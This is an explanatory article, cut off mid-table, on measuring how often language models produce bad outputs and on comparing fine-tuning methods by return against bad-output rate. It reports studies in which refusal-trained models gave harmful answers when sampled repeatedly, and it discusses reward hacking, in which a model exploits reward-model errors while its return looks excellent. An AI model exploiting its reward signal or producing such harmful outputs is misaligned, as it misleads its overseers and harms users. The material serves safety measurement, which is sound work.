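# Measuring how often a language model produces bad outputs, and comparing training methods by return against bad-output rate

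## What is measured: the total probability of a bad output

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a user's question, it produces an output piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs. After the initial training on large amounts of text, developers fine-tune the model, or train it further, to make its typical outputs helpful and harmless. A fine-tuned model can still produce something seriously undesirable once in thousands or millions of outputs.

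Researchers measure the risk of bad outputs as the total probability that the model assigns to them. An output is bad if it meets a stated yes-or-no criterion. Researchers can then use this probability to check whether one fine-tuning method leaves fewer rare failures than another, and how much ordinary quality is lost in exchange.

### The probability of an output

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $T$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is therefore a product:

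$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If an output has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, its own probability is 0.001.

A prompt thus fixes a distribution over all possible outputs, but there are far too many outputs to list. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) point out in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that the number of possible sequences soon exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this happens within 20 tokens, which allow about $10^{94}$ sequences. The probability of any one output is easy to compute, but the sum over a large set of outputs usually is not, and this causes most of the difficulty in measuring rare failures.

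### Decoding settings change the distribution

Developers and users often adjust the next-token probabilities before sampling. Temperature $\tau$ divides every logit $z_i$ before the softmax, so token $i$ receives the probability $e^{z_i/\tau} / \sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}$. Values below 1 favour the likely tokens, and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. Truncation removes unlikely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k truncation keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set whose total probability passes a threshold such as 0.95. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of sampling.

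Suppose a vocabulary had only three tokens, and token C led to a bad output.

| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.00012 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.074 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Depending on the decoding settings, the same model gives the bad token a chance of 1 in 100, about 1 in 8,200, about 1 in 13, or zero. Temperature alone never makes a token impossible, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, but truncation can. A bad-output probability therefore describes a model together with its decoding settings. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a method for bounding such probabilities, includes the settings in its definition of the distribution. There is no shortcut for converting a result from one temperature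 to another, because temperature rescales the probabilities differently at each position. For this reason, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, recomputes each sequence's probability token by token for every setting.

Greedy decoding is convenient for testing because it needs only one output per prompt, but it can badly understate how often sampling produces bad outputs. Scholten and colleagues tested models that had undergone "unlearning", which is training meant to remove particular information. The information seemed to be gone under greedy decoding, but ordinary sampling brought much of it back. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several models that developers had trained to refuse them. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful greedy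 answer. When they drew 10,000 outputs per request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful output. These percentages aren't comparable as failure rates, because with sampling the model had 10,000 chances per request to produce a harmful output, and the automatic judge had 10,000 chances to make a mistake. Still, the results show that a harmless greedy answer is weak evidence about the rest of the distribution.

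A higher temperature can make a model's responses to harmful prompts vary more without making bad outputs more common. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four models at four temperatures, with five random seeds each. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts on which the verdict changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. But full compliance with the harmful requests was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because more of the outputs were incoherent.

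Greedy decoding is deterministic in theory, but the results still varied at temperature 0. Part of this variation came from inconsistency in the judge, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also documents that models served over the internet give varying answers at this setting. Some providers don't let users choose the sampling settings at all. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k that a user sets, so an outside tester measures the distribution the provider has chosen.

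### The bad-output probability, for one prompt and on average

Let $B(x, y)$ equal 1 if the output $y$ is a bad response to the prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise. The bad-output probability for one prompt is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that meet the criterion:

$$P_{\text{bad}}(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, B(x, y)$$

Angell and colleagues call this quantity the query-risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

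The total probability of a bad output is the sum of the probabilities of all the bad outputs, so it can be far larger than the probability of any one of them. If 10,000 different phrasings of an insult each have a probability of one in a billion, the chance of an insult in some phrasing is one in 100,000. Researchers sometimes use a single phrasing as a stand-in for the total. For much of their work, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one specific sentence containing dangerous chemical or biological information, because it takes only one pass through the model. That probability is a lower bound, possibly a very loose one, on the probability of useful instructions in any wording.

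To describe a model's behaviour in use, one averages over a distribution $D$ of prompts:

$$P_{\text{bad}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[P_{\text{bad}}(x)\right]$$

Both the prompt and the model's output are now random. Two models can have the same average bad-output probability, say one in 10,000, but spread it differently across prompts. The first has exactly that probability on every prompt. The second always produces a bad output on one prompt in 10,000 and never does on the rest. A person who sends a single random prompt runs the same risk with either model, but the risks differ for a person who keeps resending the same prompt. With enough tries, the first model will probably produce a bad output, while the second will either produce one on the first try or never produce one.

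Published studies differ in whether the output, the prompt, or both are random. Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed, so only the output is random. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, run small models at temperature 0, where the input determines the output, and estimate how often an input from a precisely specified distribution makes the model produce a particular token. The probabilities they study lie between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, let both the prompt and the output vary. In one of their experiments, they sample five outputs for each of 10,000 prompts.

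An average also means little unless the reader knows which prompts it was taken over. Angell and colleagues' 313 requests all ask for something harmful, while Zhao and colleagues mix adversarial prompts with ordinary ones, so the same model could score very differently on the two sets.

### Why one in a million matters

Suppose that the average bad-output probability is one in a million, and that a million independent queries arrive, each answered once. The expected number of bad outputs is $10^6 \times 10^{-6} = 1$. The chance of at least one is

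$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. (Angell and colleagues use the same figures and equate this chance with the expected count of 1, an approximation that works only when the expected count is far below 1.) After three million queries the chance reaches 95%. A service that answers a billion queries a day should expect about 1,000 bad outputs daily.

A test before release is much smaller. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries. With 1,000 queries and one output for each, the developer of this model would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing even one such failure.

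### What counts as bad

The simplest criterion is a list of words. In their smallest experiment, Zhao and colleagues count an output as bad if it contains any token from a hand-picked list, mostly of swear words. A list is easy to apply, produces consistent results, and is explicit about what it covers. It works for measuring swearing, but much less well for measuring harm. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes the flaws in its own keyword score, which adds ten points for each listed word that appears in a response. A refusal explaining that the requested information would be "harmful and illegal" scores 30, while a dangerous answer that avoids the listed words scores 0. The matching also ignores word boundaries, so "harmless" counts as "harm" and "drugstore" as "drug". The study tested only ten prompts, but these flaws come from the scoring rule rather than the sample.

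Another approach uses a reward model, which is a trained model that scores a prompt and an output with one number, $r(x, y)$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. Developers collect pairs of outputs for the same prompt, record which one people prefer, and fit the scores so that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

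An output that scores two points higher than another has about an 88% probability of being preferred. An output counts as bad if its score falls below a chosen threshold. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at −5 for a reward model whose scores ran from about −7 to 7, and at −7 for another whose scores ran from about −10 to 10. They chose these thresholds after reading outputs, so that most of the outputs below them were egregiously bad. They accept that they miss some undesirable outputs. A higher threshold would have caught more of these, but also more outputs that were merely nonsensical or off topic.

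Any threshold has two weaknesses. The formula above depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so training does not set a common zero point across prompts. A score of −5 may mark a terrible answer to one question and a mediocre answer to another. Low scores can also reflect quirks of the reward model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ranked single tokens by their scores under different reward models. In one model, fragments of program code filled most of the lowest places, and words for minority groups were also among the problem cases. Another model from the same developer ranked the tokens very differently. Single tokens are an artificial test, but a threshold on either model's scores would build that model's quirks into the definition of "bad".

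The remaining option is a judge, a classifier or language model that reads the output, usually with the prompt, and decides whether it is bad. Angell and colleagues use one that scores outputs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count 0.75 or more as harmful. A judge can recognise a dangerous answer in any wording and can tell a refusal from compliance, so it best matches what people usually mean by harm. Judges also make mistakes. *SITO* (2026) found that a commercial safety classifier missed about one in nine harmful English texts and flagged 1.3% of harmless ones written to look harmful. If the true rate of bad outputs were one in a million, false positives at that rate could far outnumber the real cases.

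### Reinforcement learning and return

Reward models exist mainly for training. In fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, the language model generates outputs to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The aim is to maximise the average reward, where $p_\theta$ is the model in training:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right]$$

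A reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a model that pursues its score too hard can end up with repetitive or degenerate text. Developers therefore often subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving the output distribution away from that of the original model $p_0$. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one prompt is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

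Lambert writes that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback include it as of 2026, although *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training work omits it.

Return is what remains of the average reward after the penalty, with a coefficient $\lambda$ that sets how much drift costs:

$$\text{return} = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0)\right]$$

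If training raises the probability of an output from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the logarithm for that output is about 4.6. Zhao and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.2$ in one experiment, where this would cost 0.9 points of reward, and $\lambda = 2$ in another, where it would cost 9.2. Returns are therefore comparable only between models that share a reward model, a coefficient and a starting point. (Many authors use "return" for the reward alone, without the penalty.)

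Zhao and colleagues plot each trained model by its return and its bad-output probability. For each group of training methods, they draw a separate Pareto frontier, a line through the models that no other model in the group beats on one axis while at least matching on the other. They also repeat the plot with the bad-output probability replaced by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward of the worst outputs (a stated fraction of the total).

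## Why average reward hides rare failures

In reinforcement learning, a bad output gets a low score, which lowers the average reward. Training for high average reward can therefore remove common failures, and the average can reveal any that remain, but both work much less well for rare failures. Most of the theory behind this claim concerns simplified models of training, so how far it applies to real language models is partly an empirical question.

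### Splitting the mean

For one prompt, let $P$ be the bad-output probability, and let $\mu_{\text{good}}$ and $\mu_{\text{bad}}$ be the average rewards of the good and the bad outputs. The overall average is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = (1-P)\,\mu_{\text{good}} + P\,\mu_{\text{bad}} = \mu_{\text{good}} - P\,(\mu_{\text{good}} - \mu_{\text{bad}})$$

Bad outputs lower the average reward by their probability times the gap between the average rewards of good and bad outputs. If the gap is 9 and the probability is 1 in 10,000, the average falls by 0.0009.

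Suppose model A scores 2.0 on every output. Model B scores 2.0009 on almost every output, but about one in 10,000 is terrible and scores −7. Model B's average is $0.9999 \times 2.0009 + 0.0001 \times (-7) \approx 2.0000$, the same as model A's. Its ordinary outputs are better by an amount no reader would notice, but that is enough to cancel the effect of the failures on the average.

A loss of 0.0009 in average reward would be hard to detect at all. If rewards have a standard deviation of 2 across outputs, the average over 10,000 outputs has a standard error of 0.02, more than twenty times the loss. Reducing the standard error to 0.0009 would take about five million outputs, and counting the bad outputs in a sample of that size would find about 500.

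How much a rare terrible output lowers the average reward depends on the reward scale. If such an output scored −10,000, one in 10,000 would lower the mean by about 1, which would be obvious. But Zhao and colleagues used reward models whose scores mostly stayed between −10 and 10, so even the worst output had little effect on the mean.

### A training signal that fades with the failures

REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, adjusts the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

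$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[(r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where the baseline $b$ is usually an estimate of the average reward. The algorithm can't compute this expectation exactly, so it samples a batch of outputs and averages over them. Sampled outputs that score below the baseline become less probable. As Zhao and colleagues point out, training pushes a bad output down directly only if the batch contains it. Otherwise its probability falls only indirectly, when other outputs gain probability or when the model generalises from similar outputs that the batch did contain.

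If the bad-output probability is 1 in 10,000 on every prompt, a batch of 250 contains at least one bad output with probability

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{250} \approx 0.025$$

or about once in 40 steps. Zhao and colleagues used batches of 250 for one of their models and 80 for a larger one, where the wait would be about 125 steps. At one in a million, even the batch of 250 would contain a bad output only once in 4,000 steps.

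Sampling doesn't bias the update. A bad output gets a strong push on the few steps when it appears, and over many steps the average push is correct. The trouble is that the correct average push is itself tiny. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, study a "tabular" model, which has a separate adjustable logit for every possible output instead of a neural network. In the one-prompt case, the exact gradient for an output's logit is

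$$p(y)\,\left(r(y) - \mathbb{E}[r]\right)$$

If an output has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a reward 9 below average, training pushes against it with a strength of −0.0009, which is the probability multiplied by the reward difference. This push weakens in proportion as the output becomes rarer.

The simplest case has one good output and one bad output, with a reward gap of $\Delta$. Following the exact gradient in small steps gives

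$$\frac{dP}{dt} = -2\Delta\, P^2 (1-P)^2$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. Once $P$ is small, it falls roughly as $1/(2\Delta t)$. With a gap of 9, going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes 500 units of training time, and going from there to 1 in 100,000 takes another 5,000.

Mei and colleagues proved more generally that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learning rate is at most 1, the gap between the average reward and the best possible reward eventually shrinks no faster than in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. They also proved that, with a suitable learning rate, the gap shrinks at least that fast. Each further tenfold reduction therefore takes roughly ten times as many steps.

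Other algorithms can avoid this slowness. Mei and colleagues showed that an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the distribution spread out, makes convergence exponentially fast, but the resulting distribution keeps some probability on every output, including the bad ones. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) extends the lower bound to any constant step size, but also gives an adaptive step size with which the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. These results assume exact gradients. A real training run estimates gradients from samples, and larger steps would probably amplify the sampling noise too.

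There is also a result for neural networks. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for a single prompt

$$\left\| \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] \right\| \le 6\, L\, \gamma\, \sigma^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the output length in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits respond to the parameters, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's outputs. When nearly all outputs to a prompt earn the same reward, the prompt contributes almost nothing to training, whether that reward is high or low. Adam, the standard optimiser, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, which leaves such a prompt's share of it small. The authors proved a similar bound for PPO, another widely used algorithm.

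With only two possible rewards, $\sigma = \Delta\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, so the bound shrinks with the cube root of the bad-output probability $P$. A thousandfold fall in $P$ lowers the bound only tenfold. This is much weaker than the tabular result, but the actual gradient can be far smaller than the bound.

Razin and colleagues mainly studied the opposite case, prompts on which a model almost always does equally badly. They found many such prompts in three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, and reinforcement learning barely improved the model's performance on them. Higher learning rates, a temperature adjustment and entropy bonuses were not enough to fix this. A preliminary round of supervised training on good answers helped. In some datasets, using only 1% of the prompts for that round led to 96% of the reward achieved by using all of them. The equivalent remedy for rare failures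 would be to produce bad outputs deliberately and train against them, as Zhao and colleagues do.

In practice, good outputs also differ in reward, so a prompt with rare failures may still have a large gradient, but most of it comes from differences among the good outputs. If the good outputs have a reward variance of 1, a bad output with probability 1 in 10,000 and a reward 9 below their average adds about 0.0081 to the variance, less than 1% of the total.

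A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily help. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can train a language model extremely slowly if it gives similar scores to the outputs the language model is likely to produce. The paper's experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, supported this. The theorem is about the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, and removing the failures in the example would raise it by only 0.0009, so the theorem applies to rare failures mostly by analogy. The analogy is that recognising every bad output is of limited use if the language model seldom produces one during training.

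### The best model under a KL penalty

A KL penalty adds a limit that no amount of training can overcome. Let $\beta = 1/\lambda$, so that a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty. For one prompt, the return of a model $p$ is

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\left[r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}\right]$$

Now define another distribution by reweighting the original model's outputs:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

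Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log p^*(y) - \log p_0(y) + \log Z\right]$. Substituting this into the return cancels the terms in $p_0$ and leaves

$$J(p) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The divergence is zero when $p = p^*$ and positive otherwise, so $p^*$ is the only distribution with the highest return. Zhao and colleagues use this result to justify measuring average performance by return, since a model's return shows how close it is to the optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same formula by treating the original model as a prior and the reward as evidence.

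Suppose that the original model produces a bad output 1% of the time, that bad outputs score −7 and good ones +2, and that the penalty coefficient $1/\beta$ is 2. Reweighting multiplies the odds of a bad output by $e^{-9/2} \approx 0.011$:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 0.0111 \approx 0.00011$$

The model with the highest possible return still produces about 1.1 bad outputs per 10,000. This is a ninetyfold improvement, but training for return does not reward lowering the rate further.

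The optimal bad-output rate depends strongly on the strength of the penalty. With a coefficient of 0.2, the factor would be $e^{-45}$ and the optimal rate about 3 in $10^{22}$. If a model trained with that penalty still produced bad outputs at a measurable rate, then probably either training was unfinished or the reward model scored the alternatives on those prompts almost as low as the bad outputs.

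### The price of going below the optimum

Zhao and colleagues argue, in an informal proof sketch, that a KL penalty forces a tradeoff between return and bad-output probability. If the original model gives bad outputs any probability, so does the optimum $p^*$, because $e^{\beta r}$ is never zero. Any model with a lower bad-output probability therefore differs from $p^*$ and has a lower return. A model far from the optimum can improve both at once, but near the optimum it has to give up return to make bad outputs less likely.

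The formula for $J$ also gives the smallest possible sacrifice. What follows is a derivation for an ideal case, not an experimental finding. Let $P^*$ be the bad-output probability of $p^*$, and suppose a developer wants to change it to $q$. The cheapest way is to rescale all the bad outputs by one factor and all the good outputs by another, keeping the proportions within each group. The KL divergence then reduces to that between two biased coins, and the loss of return is

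$$\text{cost}(q) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[q\log\frac{q}{P^*} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-P^*}\right]$$

Removing bad outputs completely costs $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1-P^*)$, or approximately $P^*/\beta$ when $P^*$ is small. In the example this is about 0.0002 reward units.

| Bad outputs per 10,000 | Loss of return |
|---|---|
| 1.12 (the optimum) | 0 |
| 0.56 | 0.00003 |
| 0.11 | 0.00015 |
| 0 | 0.00022 |

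The first reductions are the cheapest. Halving the bad-output probability costs only about 15% as much as eliminating it.

Over many prompts, the reward lost by removing all bad outputs is the average of the amounts lost on each prompt. That amount may not be small on every prompt. If half of the optimal model's outputs to some prompt were bad, removing them all would lose 1.4 reward units on that prompt.

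The derivation assumes that the model can change its bad outputs without affecting the others. A neural network uses the same parameters for both, so real training methods will usually lose more return than the derivation predicts. If $P^*$ is small on average and a method still loses a lot of return, the KL penalty can explain only part of the loss, and the rest must come from unfinished training or side effects on good outputs.

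### Statistics that register the tail

Several statistics describe the low end of the reward distribution better than the mean does. The threshold probability, $\Pr(r < \eta)$, is the bad-output probability when "bad" means a reward below $\eta$. The quantile at level $\alpha$ is the reward that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outputs:

$$Q_\alpha = \min\{v : \Pr(r \le v) \ge \alpha\}$$

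CVaR is the average reward within that worst fraction:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha Q_u\, du = \max_\eta \left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\eta - r,\, 0)\right]\right\}$$

The best $\eta$ in the second expression is the quantile. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this form so that the tail threshold can be learned during training when CVaR is the objective.

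The table below compares models A and B with two others. Model C scores −20 once in 10,000 outputs and 2.0022 otherwise. Model D scores −4.9 once in 100 and 2.0697 otherwise. The threshold is −5, and the quantile and CVaR cover the worst 0.1% of outputs.

| Model | Mean | Probability below −5 | Quantile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 2.00 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
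| C | 2.00 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.00 | −0.20 |
| D | 2.00 | 0 | −4.90 | −4.90 |

The threshold probability doesn't measure severity, so it can't be used to tell B from C. It also doesn't count near misses, so D looks as safe as A even though 1% of D's outputs fall just short of counting as bad. The quantile doesn't measure anything beyond it. At the 0.1% level, it doesn't reflect the failures of B and C, which make up only 0.01% of outputs.

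CVaR separates all four models, but it mixes how often failures occur with how severe they are. A model whose worst 0.1% of outputs all scored a harmless 1.10 would have the same CVaR as B. CVaR also depends on the chosen fraction: for the worst 0.01%, B's would be −7, because the average would no longer include any good outputs. And because CVaR averages scores, it relies on the reward model to measure how much worse one terrible output is than another.

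Computing CVaR over a small fraction of outputs also leaves little data. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used the worst 0.01% of 50,000 outputs, which is five outputs per trained model, though they averaged the results over ten training runs. In the other, they used the worst 0.3% of 10,000 outputs, which is thirty.

### When a bad output earns a high reward

All of these statistics depend on bad outputs scoring low. If the reward model overrates a bad output, that output is counted among the best, and training makes it more common. Developers rely partly on the KL penalty to limit the effect of such errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when the penalty is enough.

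Kwa and colleagues write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of the output and $X$ is the reward model's error. Their result depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. They proved that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some other model has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. When the true value is light-tailed and only the errors are heavy-tailed, such a model can be no better than the original in true value.

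The proof shifts a small amount of probability onto outputs with enormous rewards. Suppose the chance of a reward above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for large $x$. Under the original model, a reward above 10,000 then has probability $10^{-12}$. Outputs above that level have an average reward of 15,000, so raising their probability to 1 in 1,000 adds about 15 to the overall average. The KL divergence is only about $0.001 \times \log(10^{9}) \approx 0.02$, so a coefficient of 2 gives a penalty of 0.04. The model now exploits an error in the reward model once in 1,000 outputs, but its return looks excellent. If the chance of exceeding $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, the same shift would have a KL divergence of about 10, and the penalty of about 20 would exceed the gain of about 10.

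Kwa and colleagues showed that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the optimal model's true value grow without limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice. Errors that average zero at every level of true value don't guarantee this result, because a reward model that makes large errors only on mediocre outputs can still give those outputs its highest scores.

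The reward models tested looked mostly light-tailed. One 7-billion-parameter reward model gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 outputs of a chat model, though its scores for random token sequences were ambiguous. The best sequence found in a search for unusually high scores was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, for a gain in average reward of less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so worse errors may exist.

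The theorem shows that catastrophic models with high return exist, but not that training produces them, and Kwa and colleagues think the outcome depends on the course of training. A reward model with a finite set of possible inputs can't strictly be heavy-tailed, so the result matters only if its scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over a wide enough range. A bounded reward rules the problem out, but imposing the bound by clipping can make the reward less accurate if real gains and losses are sometimes extreme.

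Another option is to replace the KL divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, analyse limits on the Rényi divergence, which for an order $a > 1$ is

$$D_a(p \,\|\, p_0) = \frac{1}{a-1}\log \sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{a-1}$$

Higher-order Rényi divergence puts far more weight than KL on outputs whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the example with rewards above 10,000, the order-2 divergence is about 13.8, compared with 0.02 for KL. Zhang and colleagues proved that limiting this divergence bounds the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy tails. Their proof doesn't cover power laws like the one in the example. They note that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they artificially made the rewards heavy-tailed for one set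 of experiments. In those experiments, and in others where they attacked the reward model with chosen tokens, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the reward closer to the intended objective than KL penalties did.

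## Exact calculation: adding up the probabilities of bad outputs

If outputs are very short, a program can compute the probability of a bad output by checking every possible output and adding up the probabilities of the bad ones. The result has no sampling error, however rare the bad outputs are. For longer outputs, a partial search can still give upper and lower bounds on the true value.

### Two tokens

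Zhao and colleagues did the full calculation in their smallest experiment. They used DistilGPT2, a small language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, to continue the prompt "This man is a" by at most two tokens. They counted an output as bad if it contained any of 19 listed tokens.

The calculation starts with one forward pass, a single run of the model, on the prompt. This gives the probability of every possible first token, and the program adds up the probabilities of the listed ones. Those outputs are bad whatever comes second. For each remaining first token, the program appends the token to the prompt, runs the model again, adds up the probabilities of the listed second tokens, and multiplies the sum by the probability of the first token. If $W$ is the list, the total is

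$$P_{\text{bad}}(x) = \sum_{a \in W} p(a \mid x) + \sum_{a \notin W} p(a \mid x) \sum_{b \in W} p(b \mid x, a)$$

This takes about 50,000 forward passes, which Zhao and colleagues call samples even though nothing is random. The calculation let the researchers track the probability of a bad output throughout training, even as bad outputs became rare.

A vocabulary of three tokens, with C as the only bad one, is small enough to work by hand.

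| Text so far | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Prompt, A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Prompt, B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The bad-output probability for two tokens is $0.02 + 0.70 \times 0.01 + 0.28 \times 0.10 = 0.055$. More than half of it comes from outputs that begin with B, although B is much less likely than A.

### Longer outputs

For any length, let $V_n(s)$ be the probability that a listed token appears within the next $n$ tokens, given that the text so far is $s$ and contains none. Then $V_0(s) = 0$ and

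$$V_n(s) = \sum_{a \in W} p(a \mid x, s) + \sum_{a \notin W} p(a \mid x, s)\, V_{n-1}(sa)$$

where $sa$ is the text with token $a$ added. (If $a$ ends the output, its second term is zero.) The bad-output probability for outputs of up to $T$ tokens is $V_T$ of the empty text.

The program needs a separate forward pass for every harmless text of up to $T-1$ tokens, so the number of passes grows roughly as the vocabulary size to the power $T-1$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three-token outputs need 2.5 billion passes and four-token outputs need 125 trillion. At a million passes per second, these would take about 42 minutes and four years, respectively. In their larger experiments, Zhao and colleagues allowed outputs of up to 20 and 100 tokens and estimated the probability from samples.

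A general shortcut is unlikely to exist. Pachet and Roy (2026) proved in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that computing even the probability that an output ends at exactly a given length is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which has no known efficient method. Their proof constructs an artificial model that writes $m$ random bits as true or false values for the formula's variables, then stops if those values satisfy the formula. The probability of stopping there is the number of solutions divided by $2^m$. If the model wrote a swear word instead of stopping, the same argument would apply to the probability that an output contains a word from a list of swear words. The theorem concerns the worst case, so the calculation could still be easier for a particular trained model.

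Exact calculation is difficult because a language model's next token can depend on everything before it. If it depended only on the previous token, all texts ending in the same token could share one calculation, and about 50,000 passes would be enough for any length. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses this idea. A hidden Markov model, which summarises the text so far as one of a fixed number of states, is trained to imitate a language model. A program can then efficiently compute the exact probability that the imitation's output meets any criterion a simple state machine can check, including a word list. But the language model's own probability may differ, and even a small difference could be much larger than a rate of one in a million.

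### Bounds from a partial search

A program can also stop early and keep track of what it has not explored. Let $F$ be the total probability of the outputs it has found to be bad, and $U$ the total probability of all the branches it has left unexplored. At one extreme, everything unexplored is harmless, and at the other, everything unexplored is bad, so

$$F \le P_{\text{bad}}(x) \le F + U$$

In the three-token example, the bounds tighten as follows.

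| Texts explored | Found bad | Unexplored | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.020 | 0.98 | 0.020 to 1 |
| Prompt and A | 0.027 | 0.28 | 0.027 to 0.307 |
| Prompt, A and B | 0.055 | 0 | exactly 0.055 |

Exploring B before A would give an interval of 0.048 to 0.748 at the second step. Exploring the most probable branch first narrows the interval faster here, while exploring the most suspicious branch first raises the lower bound faster.

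*BEAVER* always explores the most probable unresolved text. Its authors proved that no other search of this kind can resolve every text above a chosen probability in fewer forward passes. They tested five open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, on 300 prompts per task. In one task an output was bad if it contained a real email address from a list of 3,294, and in another if a toxicity classifier flagged it. The rates below are averages over prompts that included instructions designed to provoke bad outputs, so they don't describe ordinary use. (The paper gives the probability of acceptable outputs, and the table converts it.)

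| Model | Leaked email address | Toxic text |
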